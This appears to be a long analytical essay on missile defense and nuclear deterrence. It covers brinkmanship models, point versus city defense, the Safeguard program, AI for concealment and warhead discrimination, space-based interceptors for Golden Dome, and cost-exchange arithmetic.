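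He built on Schelling's idea of brinkmanship. No sane leader would deliberately start a war that would destroy his own country, so a threat to do so isn't believable. But leaders can take steps, such as sending troops or raising alert levels, that raise the risk that the crisis escalates out of control. Both sides share this risk. The crisis continues until one side finds the risk too high and gives in, or until the crisis does escalate out of control.

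Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear attack that it would accept in order to win the dispute. If winning is worth *w*, giving in costs *s* and a nuclear attack costs *d*, then

resolve = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

A shield that is a fraction *e* effective reduces the expected loss from an attack from *d* to (1 − *e*)*d*, which raises its owner's resolve, the risk the owner will accept. With the invented values *w* = 5, *s* = 5 and *d* = 95, resolve is 10 percent without a shield, 19 percent with a shield that is 50 percent effective, 42 percent with one that is 80 percent effective, and 69 percent with one that is 90 percent effective.

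More resolve is an advantage up to a point. In Powell's model, a better-protected United States is more likely to intervene and its opponent is more likely to back down, but both effects are small unless the shield is very good.

A fairly good shield raises the risk of nuclear war by making it less clear which side is more resolute. Crises happen only when each side is unsure of this. If everyone knows that one side would go further, the other gives in at once and nobody runs any risk. A small state whose government is fighting to survive is usually the more determined side, so the United States stays out. Once the United States has a fairly good shield, each side can believe that the other will give in first, so both push harder.

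Powell found that as the shield improves, the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States keeps rising until the shield is very effective. The shield has to be almost flawless before an attack is less likely than it would be with no shield. Even the probability that a warhead gets through the shield and lands rises at first, and it starts to fall only when the shield is very effective. At the time, the reported design goal for the American system was 95 percent effectiveness against a small attack. William Perry, a former defense secretary, thought it might achieve 80 to 90 percent on the test range and much less in a real war.

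This can happen even when no one overrates the shield. In Powell's model, the Americans know exactly how good it is, and they push harder because a crisis that goes wrong would now do them less harm. On average they come out ahead because they get their way more often, but the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American city rises. A voter might reasonably reject that trade-off even if a strategist would accept it.

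In this simple model, every nuclear attack is the same kind of event, and the two sides can decide when to quit but not how fast the danger grows. The main result depends less on these simplifications than on the assumption that people who feel safer take more risks.

### Two cities or twenty

Damage limitation is the policy of reducing the harm a rival could do in a nuclear war, by counterforce strikes, defenses or both. Its supporters start from the possibility that deterrence will fail. Colin Gray, a strategist who influenced American policy from the 1970s on, considered preventing nuclear war his most important subject. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), he was convinced that thinking through what to do if deterrence failed was prudent and could also make failure less likely. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* rejects the claims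 that useful damage limitation is impossible and that it can be totally reliable.

Losing two cities would be the worst disaster in a country's history, but losing twenty would be far worse, and a government that could save the other eighteen would need a very good reason not to. A shield that cuts the loss from twenty cities to two reduces the expected loss unless it also makes war at least ten times as likely.

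That calculation favors the shield, but it assumes a war in which the shield works well. In the worked example, that is the war A starts. In the war B starts, the shield reduces the number of warheads that land from 1,000 to 864, and this benefit is canceled if that war becomes about 16 percent more likely.

Supporters also argue that a shield makes threats believable. The United States has promised to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons, but an enemy may doubt that Americans would sacrifice their own cities to do so. Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary under George W. Bush, said in testimony quoted by Powell that deliberate vulnerability could let rogue states hold Americans "hostage to nuclear blackmail". In *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, Builder (1978) went further and argued that the United States should seek the ability to strike an enemy's nuclear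 forces first, because having that ability would deter conflict. He questioned the general belief that it was inherently destabilizing.

The opposing school holds that mutual vulnerability has made this competition pointless. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a scholarly discussion of the subject, associates the view with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Glaser. Members of this school reply that no leader would risk a country on a shield that had never faced a real attack. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that a decision that brought even one bomb down on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". Glaser and Fetter expected a limited shield to give American leaders little extra freedom, since they would still worry about their cities. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asked whether the president would simply believe an AI system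 that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

For damage limitation to work, A must be able to destroy or stop nearly all of B's weapons, and B must be unable to restore its threat cheaply. The second condition was not met in the 1960s. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls leading a Pentagon study that supported McNamara's view that offense was cheaper. Cheaper and more accurate interceptors could change that result. A shield makes its owner's threats believable by making the owner more willing to run risks, but in Powell's model that same willingness raises the chance of an attack.

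The reply about the untested shield works only if leaders regard even a few warheads as too many and their rivals are sure that they do. If B knew that A's president would never trust the shield, B would have no reason to launch early, and the shield would merely be a waste of money. But A's president has to plan for the shield failing, while B's generals have to plan for it working, so B can launch early out of fear of a first strike that A would never have ordered. People can therefore consistently argue both that no leader would rely on a shield and that shields invite first strikes.

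How far B should trust A's caution depends partly on how leaders have behaved. In *The Revolution that Failed*, the book that H-Diplo's contributors discuss, Brendan Rittenhouse Green asks why the superpowers, especially the United States, kept competing for nuclear advantage between 1969 and 1979, when both already had large nuclear forces. If mutual vulnerability had removed the reason to compete, they should have stopped. Their behavior doesn't prove that either government would have started a war over a small advantage, but it gave each side's planners little reason to assume that the other wouldn't.

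## Does it matter whether a shield protects missiles or cities?

Country A was tempted to strike first because its shield protected its cities. If the interceptors had guarded only A's missiles, B's surviving warheads would still have reached A's cities, so the shield would have given A little added reason to attack.

Strategists' standard test of a missile defense is what it protects. Defending retaliatory forces preserves deterrence because it keeps a rival from disarming the defending country, while defending the population erodes deterrence because it weakens the rival's retaliation. Strategists call the protection of a small target such as a missile silo point defense, and the protection of cities or a whole country area defense. The test implies, uncomfortably, that a government should shield its missiles and leave its people undefended.

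### Fifty interceptors, two uses

Suppose a country has 100 silos with one missile in each. An attacker sends two warheads at every silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so about four missiles are left for retaliation.

If the country has 50 perfect interceptors and secretly assigns two to each of 25 silos, all 25 survive. About three of the other 75 survive by luck, for a total of about 28. If the country instead puts the interceptors around its cities and the attacker aims all 200 warheads there, 150 get through.

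| | Missiles that survive an attack on the silos | Warheads that land in an attack on the cities |
|---|---|---|
| No interceptors | 4 | 200 |
| 50 interceptors that hit half the time | 12 | 175 |
| 50 perfect interceptors | 28 | 150 |

Even the bad interceptors triple the number of surviving missiles, but they make almost no difference to the cities. A point defense of silos can let some warheads through and still succeed, because the country only needs enough missiles left to make retaliation unbearable, and 12 might do. Cities are harder to protect because a single warhead can destroy one.

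Silos are also physically easier to defend than cities. A warhead has to explode within a few hundred meters of a silo to destroy it, but it flattens ordinary buildings for kilometers around. Spinardi (2010) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* that a defender of silos can therefore ignore warheads that are going to miss and rely on the short-range Sprint interceptor, which light decoys couldn't fool. Defending the roughly 200 major American cities with Sprints would have taken an impractical number of them.

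Secrecy matters a great deal in this example. An attacker who knew which 25 silos had interceptors could send three warheads at each of those and spread the other 125 over the rest, leaving only about 12 surviving missiles instead of 28. An attacker who didn't know would have to send a third warhead at all 100 silos to leave about six. So 50 interceptors would make the attacker use 100 extra warheads, whereas around cities each interceptor cancels at most one.

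### Safeguard

The United States has tried point defense of its silos once. That effort grew out of Sentinel, the Johnson administration's thin shield against China. Ten of the fifteen areas chosen for Sentinel were major urban centers, where many residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets" because they said the sites would attract Soviet warheads.

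Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel in February 1969. Five weeks later Nixon announced Safeguard, a plan for up to twelve sites, with the first two protecting Minuteman ICBM fields in Montana and North Dakota. The full system was still meant to protect the whole population from a light attack. The purpose changed much more than the equipment, and Spinardi considers the technical difference between the two systems slight.

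Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had told Nixon before the announcement that the plan's backers had two different aims. Some wanted to protect the American deterrent and thought that a thicker defense of cities would set off a costly arms race. Others saw Safeguard as a first step toward limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, and expected to propose city defenses later. The same radars and interceptors suited both groups, which suggests that sorting defenses by what they protect is unreliable.

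The equipment borrowed from Sentinel was not well suited to defending silos. Bethe and Garwin had already pointed out that its radars were fragile, and each Safeguard site depended on just one to guide its interceptors. Relying on one radar was tolerable against a handful of Chinese missiles but not against a Soviet attack. The Army asked for two per site but didn't get them. In one analysis that reached Kissinger, the Army predicted that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. Defense Department reviewers thought a four-site system would leave 200 to 300 missiles intact after an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 warheads, but they conceded that 2,000 warheads would overwhelm it.

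Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned the administration in April 1970 that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little. The system did meet its specifications. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1975* (1978) reports that 47 of 54 tests achieved their objectives. The North Dakota site, near Grand Forks, became fully operational on October 1, 1975. The *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) notes that the Army had set that date four years earlier.

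The next day, the House of Representatives voted to shut the site down. Limited operations had begun in April, and the interceptors stayed on duty until February 1976, so Safeguard worked for longer than the single day sometimes claimed. The Army kept the long-range radar for early warning. Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, puts the cost at nearly $6 billion, and Spinardi puts it at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

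By then the treaty limits had cut the plan from twelve sites to one, and the Soviet Union had begun to deploy MIRVs. The House Appropriations Committee concluded that a single site facing such missiles would soon be almost worthless for protecting Minuteman. Army officials had already planned to close it in July 1976. Safeguard's failure is weak evidence against point defense in general, because the system was designed for one job, reassigned to another, and then limited to a size too small for either.

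### Did the treaty forbid the wrong thing?

If defending silos is stabilizing, restricting it by treaty seems perverse. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Failure of the ABM Treaty*, written as the Bush administration was preparing to abandon the agreement, makes this complaint. From about 1974, ICBMs were accurate enough to destroy other ICBMs in their silos. The treaty allowed interceptors at only one American missile field, so the Soviets could target the others without facing any defense. On this account, the treaty encouraged the Soviet buildup of silo-killing missiles in the following decade. The United States then built more missiles and considered awkward ways to protect them, such as moving them around on trains.

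Laird raised this objection at the time. In January 1971 he told Nixon that giving up the defense of the population might be acceptable in exchange for an agreement with Moscow, but that the country could not tolerate a vulnerable Minuteman force. He wanted a second agreement by the mid-1970s to address the danger to the silos.

The critics are right about the logic of point defense, but they are less convincing about how much the United States lost by signing the treaty. Protecting even a third to a half of the 1,000 Minuteman silos from several thousand warheads would have taken thousands of interceptors, and the Soviet Union could have answered by adding warheads to missiles it already had. The United States also had submarines that could retaliate if every silo were lost.

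A looser treaty would also have applied to both sides. Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, told Congress in 1972 that if the United States had insisted on one or two thousand interceptors for its silos, it would have faced the same number in the Soviet Union. Americans already worried that the Soviets might secretly upgrade their anti-aircraft missiles to stop warheads, and a large, legal Soviet silo defense would have alarmed them much more.

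### Where the test breaks down

Smith worried about breakout, a rapid move from a permitted or limited capability to a decisive one before rivals can respond. A missile shield's large radars take the longest to build. A country that had already built them to defend silos, and had factories turning out interceptors, could add interceptors around its cities fairly quickly. Geography made this worse for the Americans. Their own missile fields were mostly far from big cities, but many Soviet fields were in the middle of European Russia, where a silo defense could have grown to cover the surrounding towns.

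Limiting the range of interceptors would help keep a silo defense from also protecting cities. The short-range Sprint was little use to a distant city, while the long-range Spartan could protect both silos and cities. But engineers can extend an interceptor's range by adding another rocket stage. Software is even harder to confine to one purpose. A country could copy an AI tracking program from a silo defense to a national one almost at once, though it would still need the radars and interceptors to use it. Radars take years to build, and satellites can photograph them during construction.

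Defending a capital helps preserve a country's second strike, because the people who would order retaliation work there. The United States gives protection against decapitation, an attack on the leadership, as one aim of its planned Golden Dome shield. But defending a capital also means defending a city, and Moscow had millions of inhabitants. Leaders who expect to survive a nuclear war may also be harder to deter from starting one.

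The American position on this question was inconsistent during the treaty negotiations. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side to a defense of its capital, and the Soviets, who already had one, promptly accepted. But the Nixon administration was building defenses for missile fields, and the Senate would not pay for a site in Washington. Officials expected that such a site would give only a few extra minutes in a large attack, and that voters elsewhere would resent special protection for politicians. In January 1971 Kissinger complained that the administration was negotiating for a defense of the capital that it didn't want.

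The negotiators allowed both kinds of site and kept them so small that it hardly mattered whether Moscow's shield was meant to protect the generals or the public.

A shield that protects only missile silos can still help an aggressor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a plan of attack in which a country destroys most of its rival's missiles, holds its own remaining missiles in reserve, and threatens to destroy the rival's cities if the rival retaliates. Interceptors around the reserve would let the country sustain that threat for longer. The effect is probably modest, since an aggressor could keep its reserve on submarines instead.

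A more reliable test is how many warheads the rival could still land after absorbing a first strike. Short-range interceptors around silos barely change that number unless their owner can also destroy most of the rival's missiles. A nationwide shield lowers it, and so do better counterforce weapons, even though they are offensive.

### Hiding missiles with AI

By this measure, the safest way to protect a retaliatory force may be to hide it. A fake missile truck can draw fire away from a real one but cannot stop a warhead headed for a city. AI that kept hackers out of a nuclear command network would also help preserve the ability to retaliate without blocking the rival's missiles.

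Concealment shares the main advantage of point defense, which is that it doesn't have to work perfectly, because an attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to find every missile. If a country has 20 missile trucks and 180 convincing decoys, and an attacker has 60 warheads that always destroy their targets, 14 trucks survive on average. If the attacker's sensors can identify half of the decoys, about nine trucks still survive.

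Many analysts expect AI to help attackers more than defenders. Lin (2025) collects their arguments in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, worries that sensors everywhere, combined with analysis of huge amounts of data, will expose missile trucks and submarines. James Johnson thinks AI could make the hunt for mobile missiles faster, cheaper and more effective.

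Geist argues the opposite. *Military Deception* (2019), which he wrote with Marjory Blumenthal, starts from the fact that hiders know their own forces in detail. A hider can build a complete model of what its trucks look like to radar and use it to design fakes. The seeker has only noisy and incomplete data, some of which the hider has planted.

One technique pairs an AI system that produces fakes with another that tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. People have used it to make photographs of imaginary faces, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could also imitate the sensor signals of important military targets. Software for detecting fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil those examples by mixing false signals into its real communications. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of such tricks a "fog of war machine".

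Geist's book adds an argument from computer science. Many different arrangements of trucks and decoys could produce the same sensor readings. More data rules some of them out, but it also adds to the work of finding one that fits all the readings. In the worst case, the work grows so fast that no computer could finish it in time to plan a strike.

This limit applies to any AI, however capable. But as Lin points out, it concerns the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough if the seeker understands the problem well. Lin is more persuaded by Geist's argument that no country will do nothing while a rival learns to find its missiles. The hider can test its tricks against its own forces, while the seeker must plan without knowing what tricks it will face.

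The practical evidence is mixed. RAND researchers studied patterns designed to hide objects from image-recognition AI and found that they are hard to use outside the laboratory and even less effective against several kinds of sensor combined. Simpler methods of hiding often work better and cost less, so the findings cast more doubt on these patterns than on camouflage and decoys. China's military evidently thinks deception is worth practicing. It is training troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI will misidentify them, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025).

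Good concealment, like the other ways of making forces harder to destroy that Kent favored, could also reduce the pressure to launch early. Drawing on Geist's view, Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* similarly concludes that the fog might allow nuclear deterrence to hold. Horowitz (2026) thinks nuclear-armed states that are more confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

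Yet Geist and Blumenthal expect more vigilance, spending and fatigue if both sides become very good at deception. Neither could tell how strong the other is, and each might suspect that any display of openness is staged. The ABM Treaty, as NTI explains, relied on each country to watch the other with its own satellites and other sensors, and it banned deliberate concealment that interfered with this. A country that hid its missile trucks well enough for them to survive a first strike would also make them hard to count, and it could hide interceptors the same way.

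## What can AI do for missile defense?

A missile that survives a first strike still has to get its warhead past the rival's interceptors. How much AI could improve those interceptors depends on why missile defense is hard. Better software can speed up calculations and correct poor judgments, but it can't supply a measurement that no sensor took or change the physics of rocket flight.

Hitting a warhead in space is no longer the hardest part of missile defense. In Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*, the missile expert David Wright says that under good circumstances an interceptor can now "hit a bullet with a bullet" much of the time. But such circumstances are rare in war. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999 of the American system for intercepting ICBMs. Only two of those tests used a target that flew as far as an ICBM, and the testers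 timed every successful test so that the sun would light up the target against a dark sky.

### Telling warheads from balloons

Balloons and warheads stay together in space because the acceleration due to gravity does not depend on an object's mass. Air resistance separates them only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes.

A classifier, which is software that sorts objects into kinds, has to use other clues. Radar gives some idea of an object's size, shape and spin. Infrared sensors measure its heat, and a heavy warhead cools more slowly than a thin balloon. The way an object wobbles depends on how its weight is distributed. Each clue may be weak, but they add up according to a simple rule:

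new odds = old odds × *L₁* × *L₂* × *L₃* …

Each *L* is how many times more likely a warhead is to produce a given reading than a decoy is. Suppose an object has a one-in-ten chance of being the warhead, or odds of 1 to 9. Four independent readings, each with an *L* of 3, multiply those odds by 81, to 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance.

AI could plausibly distinguish warheads from decoys much better than present software does. A decoy has to fool several radars and infrared sensors at once, from different angles, for the whole flight, and a well-trained network might detect small inconsistencies that no engineer thought to write a rule for. U.S. kill vehicles leave a lot of room for improvement because they compare what their own infrared sensors detect with a stored description of the expected warhead and have little ability to use data from elsewhere.

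The attacker can respond by pushing every *L* toward 1. A metal-coated plastic balloon can look like a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. It may be easier to disguise the warhead instead by putting it inside a balloon too, or to give every object a different shape, coating and temperature so that none looks typical. If a reading is equally likely from a warhead and a decoy, *L* is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 no matter how intelligent the classifier is.

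Sensors also miss a great deal. A warhead is only about a meter long. According to the American Physical Society, it appears to the kill vehicle as a point of light about a minute before impact, and its shape becomes visible only in the last few seconds. The radar blackout that Bethe and Garwin described would limit sensors further. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would hide a region more than 400 kilometers across from the large radars the United States relies on for tracking. Some higher-frequency radars might still follow objects there, but fluctuating echoes would make discrimination far harder.

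A classifier also needs examples to learn from. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that realistic data would be scarce and that a rival could poison it, for instance by letting American radars watch misleading tests. The rival can test a balloon that hides a warhead indoors, out of sight. As of 2021, the American system had never faced complex countermeasures in a flight test. The decoys in its tests were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Designers could train a classifier on simulated decoys, but it might not recognize decoys they hadn't imagined.

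The way around this is to collect information that the decoys do not already reveal. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* revives an idea from Reagan's missile defense program: hitting each object with a laser pulse. The pulse boils off a little of the surface, and the vapor pushes the object sideways. The same push changes the speed of a one-kilogram balloon 300 times as much as that of a 300-kilogram warhead. Pushing an object takes far less energy than destroying it, and AI might help engineers build the lasers sooner. But nobody has deployed such a system, and the Pentagon requested no money in its 2022 budget for a more modest plan to track and sort objects with lasers on drones.

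### Choosing what to shoot at

Software also has to decide which interceptors should go after which objects. Engineers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Let *Vᵢ* be the damage to expect if object *i* gets through. For a possible decoy, that is the damage a warhead would do times the chance that the object is one. Let *pᵢⱼ* be the chance that interceptor *j* destroys object *i*, and let *xᵢⱼ* be 1 if the defender sends *j* after *i* and 0 if not. The defender chooses the *x* values that minimize

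expected damage = Σᵢ *Vᵢ* × Πⱼ (1 − *pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ*),

with each interceptor going after at most one object. The product is the chance that object *i* survives every interceptor sent at it, if they miss independently.

Forty interceptors can be assigned to ten objects in 10⁴⁰ ways, too many for any computer to check one by one. No known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, but in practice a good answer is often easy to find. If all the interceptors are equally good against a given object, the defender can get the best possible result by assigning them one at a time, each where it reduces the expected damage most. The problem gets harder when some interceptors would arrive too late, or when the defender should hold some back for a second wave. A neural network trained on millions of simulated attacks could find good assignments for such cases almost instantly.

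Better assignment of interceptors to targets may still gain nothing on its own. In the earlier example of 40 interceptors facing four warheads and six identical decoys, sending four interceptors at each object is already the best single volley, so no assignment algorithm could raise the 77 percent chance of stopping all the warheads.

A tactic called "shoot-look-shoot" would help much more. Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each object, checks which objects are still there, and spreads the other 20 over those. The chance of stopping all four warheads rises to about 98 percent, even though the defender still can't tell a warhead from a decoy. The tactic requires time for two rounds and sensors that can confirm a hit. The United States has never tested its system this way, and the American Physical Society doubts that the existing sensors could reliably confirm a warhead's destruction.

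Current practice would be to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead. At four each, the 44 American interceptors cover 11 objects. A single missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons would use up all 44.

### Two minutes to hit a rising missile

Decoys would matter less if the defender could destroy the missile before it released them, while its engines were still burning. But that leaves little time. For the Hwasong-18, a North Korean ICBM that burns solid fuel, the American Physical Society assumes that sensors detect the launch after 30 seconds and that computers calculate where to aim 15 seconds later. An interceptor in orbit must hit the missile by about 165 seconds after launch, so it has about two minutes to get there. The liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 burns for longer and allows about 220 seconds.

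If North Korea launched a Hwasong-18 missile at Boston from some of its sites, no interceptor based on a ship or drone could reach it in time without entering Chinese or Russian territory, even if the interceptor flew at five kilometers per second and was fired with no delay for a decision. The remaining option is to base interceptors in space. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) call space-based interceptors the most contentious element of Golden Dome, the nationwide shield the Trump administration wants to build.

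A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most of the interceptors are always out of range of North Korea. In 220 seconds an interceptor can reach a missile about 1,000 kilometers away, so it covers about 3 million square kilometers. The satellites would travel over a belt of about 360 million square kilometers between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south. By this rough estimate, it would take at least 115 interceptors to cover the belt once, and many more to leave no gaps as they moved. The American Physical Society's full calculation gives 400.

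| Missiles to stop | Interceptors needed, firing automatically | Interceptors needed, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Stopping ten missiles launched together from one place requires ten interceptors within reach of that place, because the rest of the constellation can't get there in time. Other satellites move into position after about 200 seconds, so missiles launched at longer intervals are easier to handle. These figures are minimums because they assume that every interceptor works and that Alaska and the northern United States are left undefended.

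Giving people 30 seconds to deliberate more than doubles the size of the constellation needed against the Hwasong-18, which creates strong pressure to let a machine decide. But a mistake could be serious, because interceptors fired at a North Korean missile would mostly fly over China, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. The system has to distinguish an ICBM from a satellite launch or a decoy rocket within seconds, so a better classifier would help a great deal.

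The American Physical Society says that better sensors and machine learning might gain some time, but that nobody has yet measured how much. If the 15 seconds of calculation were cut to zero, a rough extrapolation from its figures gives about 1,200 interceptors per Hwasong-18 instead of 1,600. That would be a useful reduction, but the remaining 1,200 are due to the missile's burn time, the interceptor's speed and the size of the Earth, which faster calculation does not change. An ICBM can also start toward one city and then veer toward another, and a computer cannot calculate that turn before the missile makes it.

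Making interceptors faster runs into the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's weight to the change in speed it can achieve:

starting weight ÷ final weight = *e*^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed).

The interceptor in the American Physical Society's design needs four kilometers per second of velocity change to fly out from its satellite and another two and a half to steer into an accelerating missile. With a typical exhaust speed of three kilometers per second, it must start out nearly nine times as heavy as it ends, so almost 90 percent of its starting weight is propellant. AI could help engineers design lighter electronics and a smaller kill vehicle. Each kilogram saved there would save about eight of propellant, but the ratio of starting to final weight would stay the same.

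### What Golden Dome's director wants from AI

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has mostly emphasized the command-and-control network. Two days into the job, he said it would be his first line of effort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in the network.

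*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes Guetlein, who told a conference that month that Golden Dome can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation." Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think people have not paid enough attention to this part of it. They think the system would have to match interceptors to missiles and set aside decoys within seconds, with no time for a person to approve each shot.

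Guetlein's plan suits a crisis that builds up over days, because people could decide in advance when the machine may fire. It is poorly suited to a surprise attack, which would come on an ordinary day, when people would still have to approve firing. A constellation just large enough for automatic firing would then be too small. Against the Hwasong-18, it would need to be more than twice the size.

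Golden Dome's managers also hope AI will save money. Marcia Holmes, the deputy director, called affordability a "real challenge" and described AI as a key part of the answer, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026).

### Could interceptors become cheaper than missiles?

In written testimony to the Senate, Guetlein (2026) conceded that using a limited supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors against growing numbers of cheaper weapons is "economically untenable" in the long term. He promised technologies that would turn the cost-exchange ratio in America's favor.

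Pimpale explains how AI might do that. In the earlier example, a $10 million interceptor faced a $1 million missile. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend ten cents for every dollar the attacker spent, and it would become rational to keep building interceptors.

In the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. Most of this is desk work that AI might do. The other 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, production would also have to become roughly 70 to 80 percent cheaper.

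Pimpale thinks much of that could happen too, because production also employs engineers and component prices include the research behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Pimpale expects AI to make a tenfold cost cut possible by the mid-2030s, but that would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. The argument also works only if the rival is well behind in AI, since otherwise its missiles would get cheaper too.

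Pimpale's longer essay estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. The launch figure assumes a price of $100 per kilogram. At today's price, which Pimpale gives as $1,600, launching alone would cost $160 billion. Much of the saving would therefore come from reusable rockets, not AI. But *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that the interceptors will account for most of the expense, which AI can do more to reduce.

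The price of one interceptor is also a poor guide to the cost-exchange ratio in space, because the defender must add hundreds of interceptors for each missile the attacker adds to a salvo. The American Physical Society puts an extra ICBM at about $20 million and, using 2012 cost estimates, finds that the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. Commercial prices are much lower now. If interceptors cost as much per tonne as Starlink satellites, matching one more Hwasong-18 would cost about $2.9 billion. At Pimpale's price of $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, it would cost $320 million, still 16 times the cost of the missile.

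A first strike could reverse this. If it destroyed 19 of every 20 missiles, the rival would have to build 20 more, for $400 million, to have one more left to fire. The defender would then spend slightly less than the rival, not counting the weapons that destroyed the other 19.

For interceptors on the ground, the ratio depends on decoys. Today's cost about $70 million each, and Pimpale expects AI to bring that down to about $3 million. Suppose the rival adds a $20 million missile with one warhead and ten convincing balloons, and the defender sends four interceptors at every object it can't rule out. At the lower price, 44 interceptors cost $132 million. If the defender can pick out the warhead, it needs only four, for $12 million, and wins the exchange. But good discrimination would not be enough at today's price, because four interceptors would cost $280 million. (Silos would add to the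 bill. Each costs about $21 million, and Pimpale doesn't expect AI to make digging and pouring concrete much cheaper.)

### How close to perfect?

*Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that there is no prospect for the foreseeable future of a defense that could withstand a major Russian or Chinese attack. Such a defense would have to stop hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads, along with dozens of decoys and new weapons built specifically to get past it. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego also led the American Physical Society's study, so their article restates that study's case more than it independently confirms it. The study looked 15 years ahead and did not consider what would happen if AI greatly sped up engineering.

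Pimpale agrees with them that a defense against an intact arsenal is probably implausible, and is optimistic only about stopping the few dozen missiles that might be left after a first strike. A single Russian submarine firing 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, one of the smaller attacks that Lamb and Grego describe, is a good test of that optimism. If all 16 missiles launched together and burned as fast as the Hwasong-18, stopping them would take about 26,000 interceptors in orbit, based on the American Physical Society's figures. Those would cost $5 billion at Pimpale's prices and $46 billion at Starlink's. A superpower could afford either, though it would be spending far more than the attacker.

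Suppose interceptors in orbit stop 90 percent of the missiles, interceptors on the ground stop 90 percent of the remaining warheads in space, and a last layer around the cities stops half of the rest. These rates are invented for illustration. With 100 warheads per attack, an average of one would land in every two attacks. If the rival's decoy balloons kept the middle layer from stopping any warheads, an average of five would land in each attack. Against 1,500 warheads, a defender with 15 times as many interceptors could expect seven or eight to land, or 75 if the balloons worked.

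A shield that good would take years to build. The American Physical Society expects a space-based system to take a decade or more, but Pimpale thinks a country far ahead in AI could do it in three to five years. AI can speed up design much more than flight testing, where the United States has made 20 intercept attempts in 25 years at $200 million to $300 million each. Production is also harder to speed up than design, because factories depend on unwritten know-how. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that the rival would have those years to work on countermeasures, and it would almost certainly notice tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit.

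AI could therefore plausibly make a missile shield nearly perfect against a few dozen surviving missiles if it made interceptors at least ten times cheaper, new sensors such as lasers could distinguish warheads from decoys, and the rival responded slowly. The sensors and the thousands of interceptors would probably be harder to build than the classifier and the software that assigns interceptors to targets.

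Such a shield would still leave other routes of attack open. Besides the underwater drones that Winter-Levy mentioned, the American Physical Society lists nuclear cruise missiles and short-range missiles launched from ships near the coast. Pimpale replies that an underwater drone can threaten only coastal targets, and that listening devices and torpedoes around the main ports could stop it. That may be right, but it would require another defense, which would need its own sensors and have to distinguish real weapons from a different set of decoys.

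## Do rivals react to shields that do not yet work?

A shield that could stop even a few dozen warheads almost perfectly is years away. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that rivals will react before then because they respond to what a defense might become. On this view, a shield can be dangerous even while it is ineffective, and a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a very ambitious goal are enough to make Russia and China deploy more warheads and new kinds of weapons.

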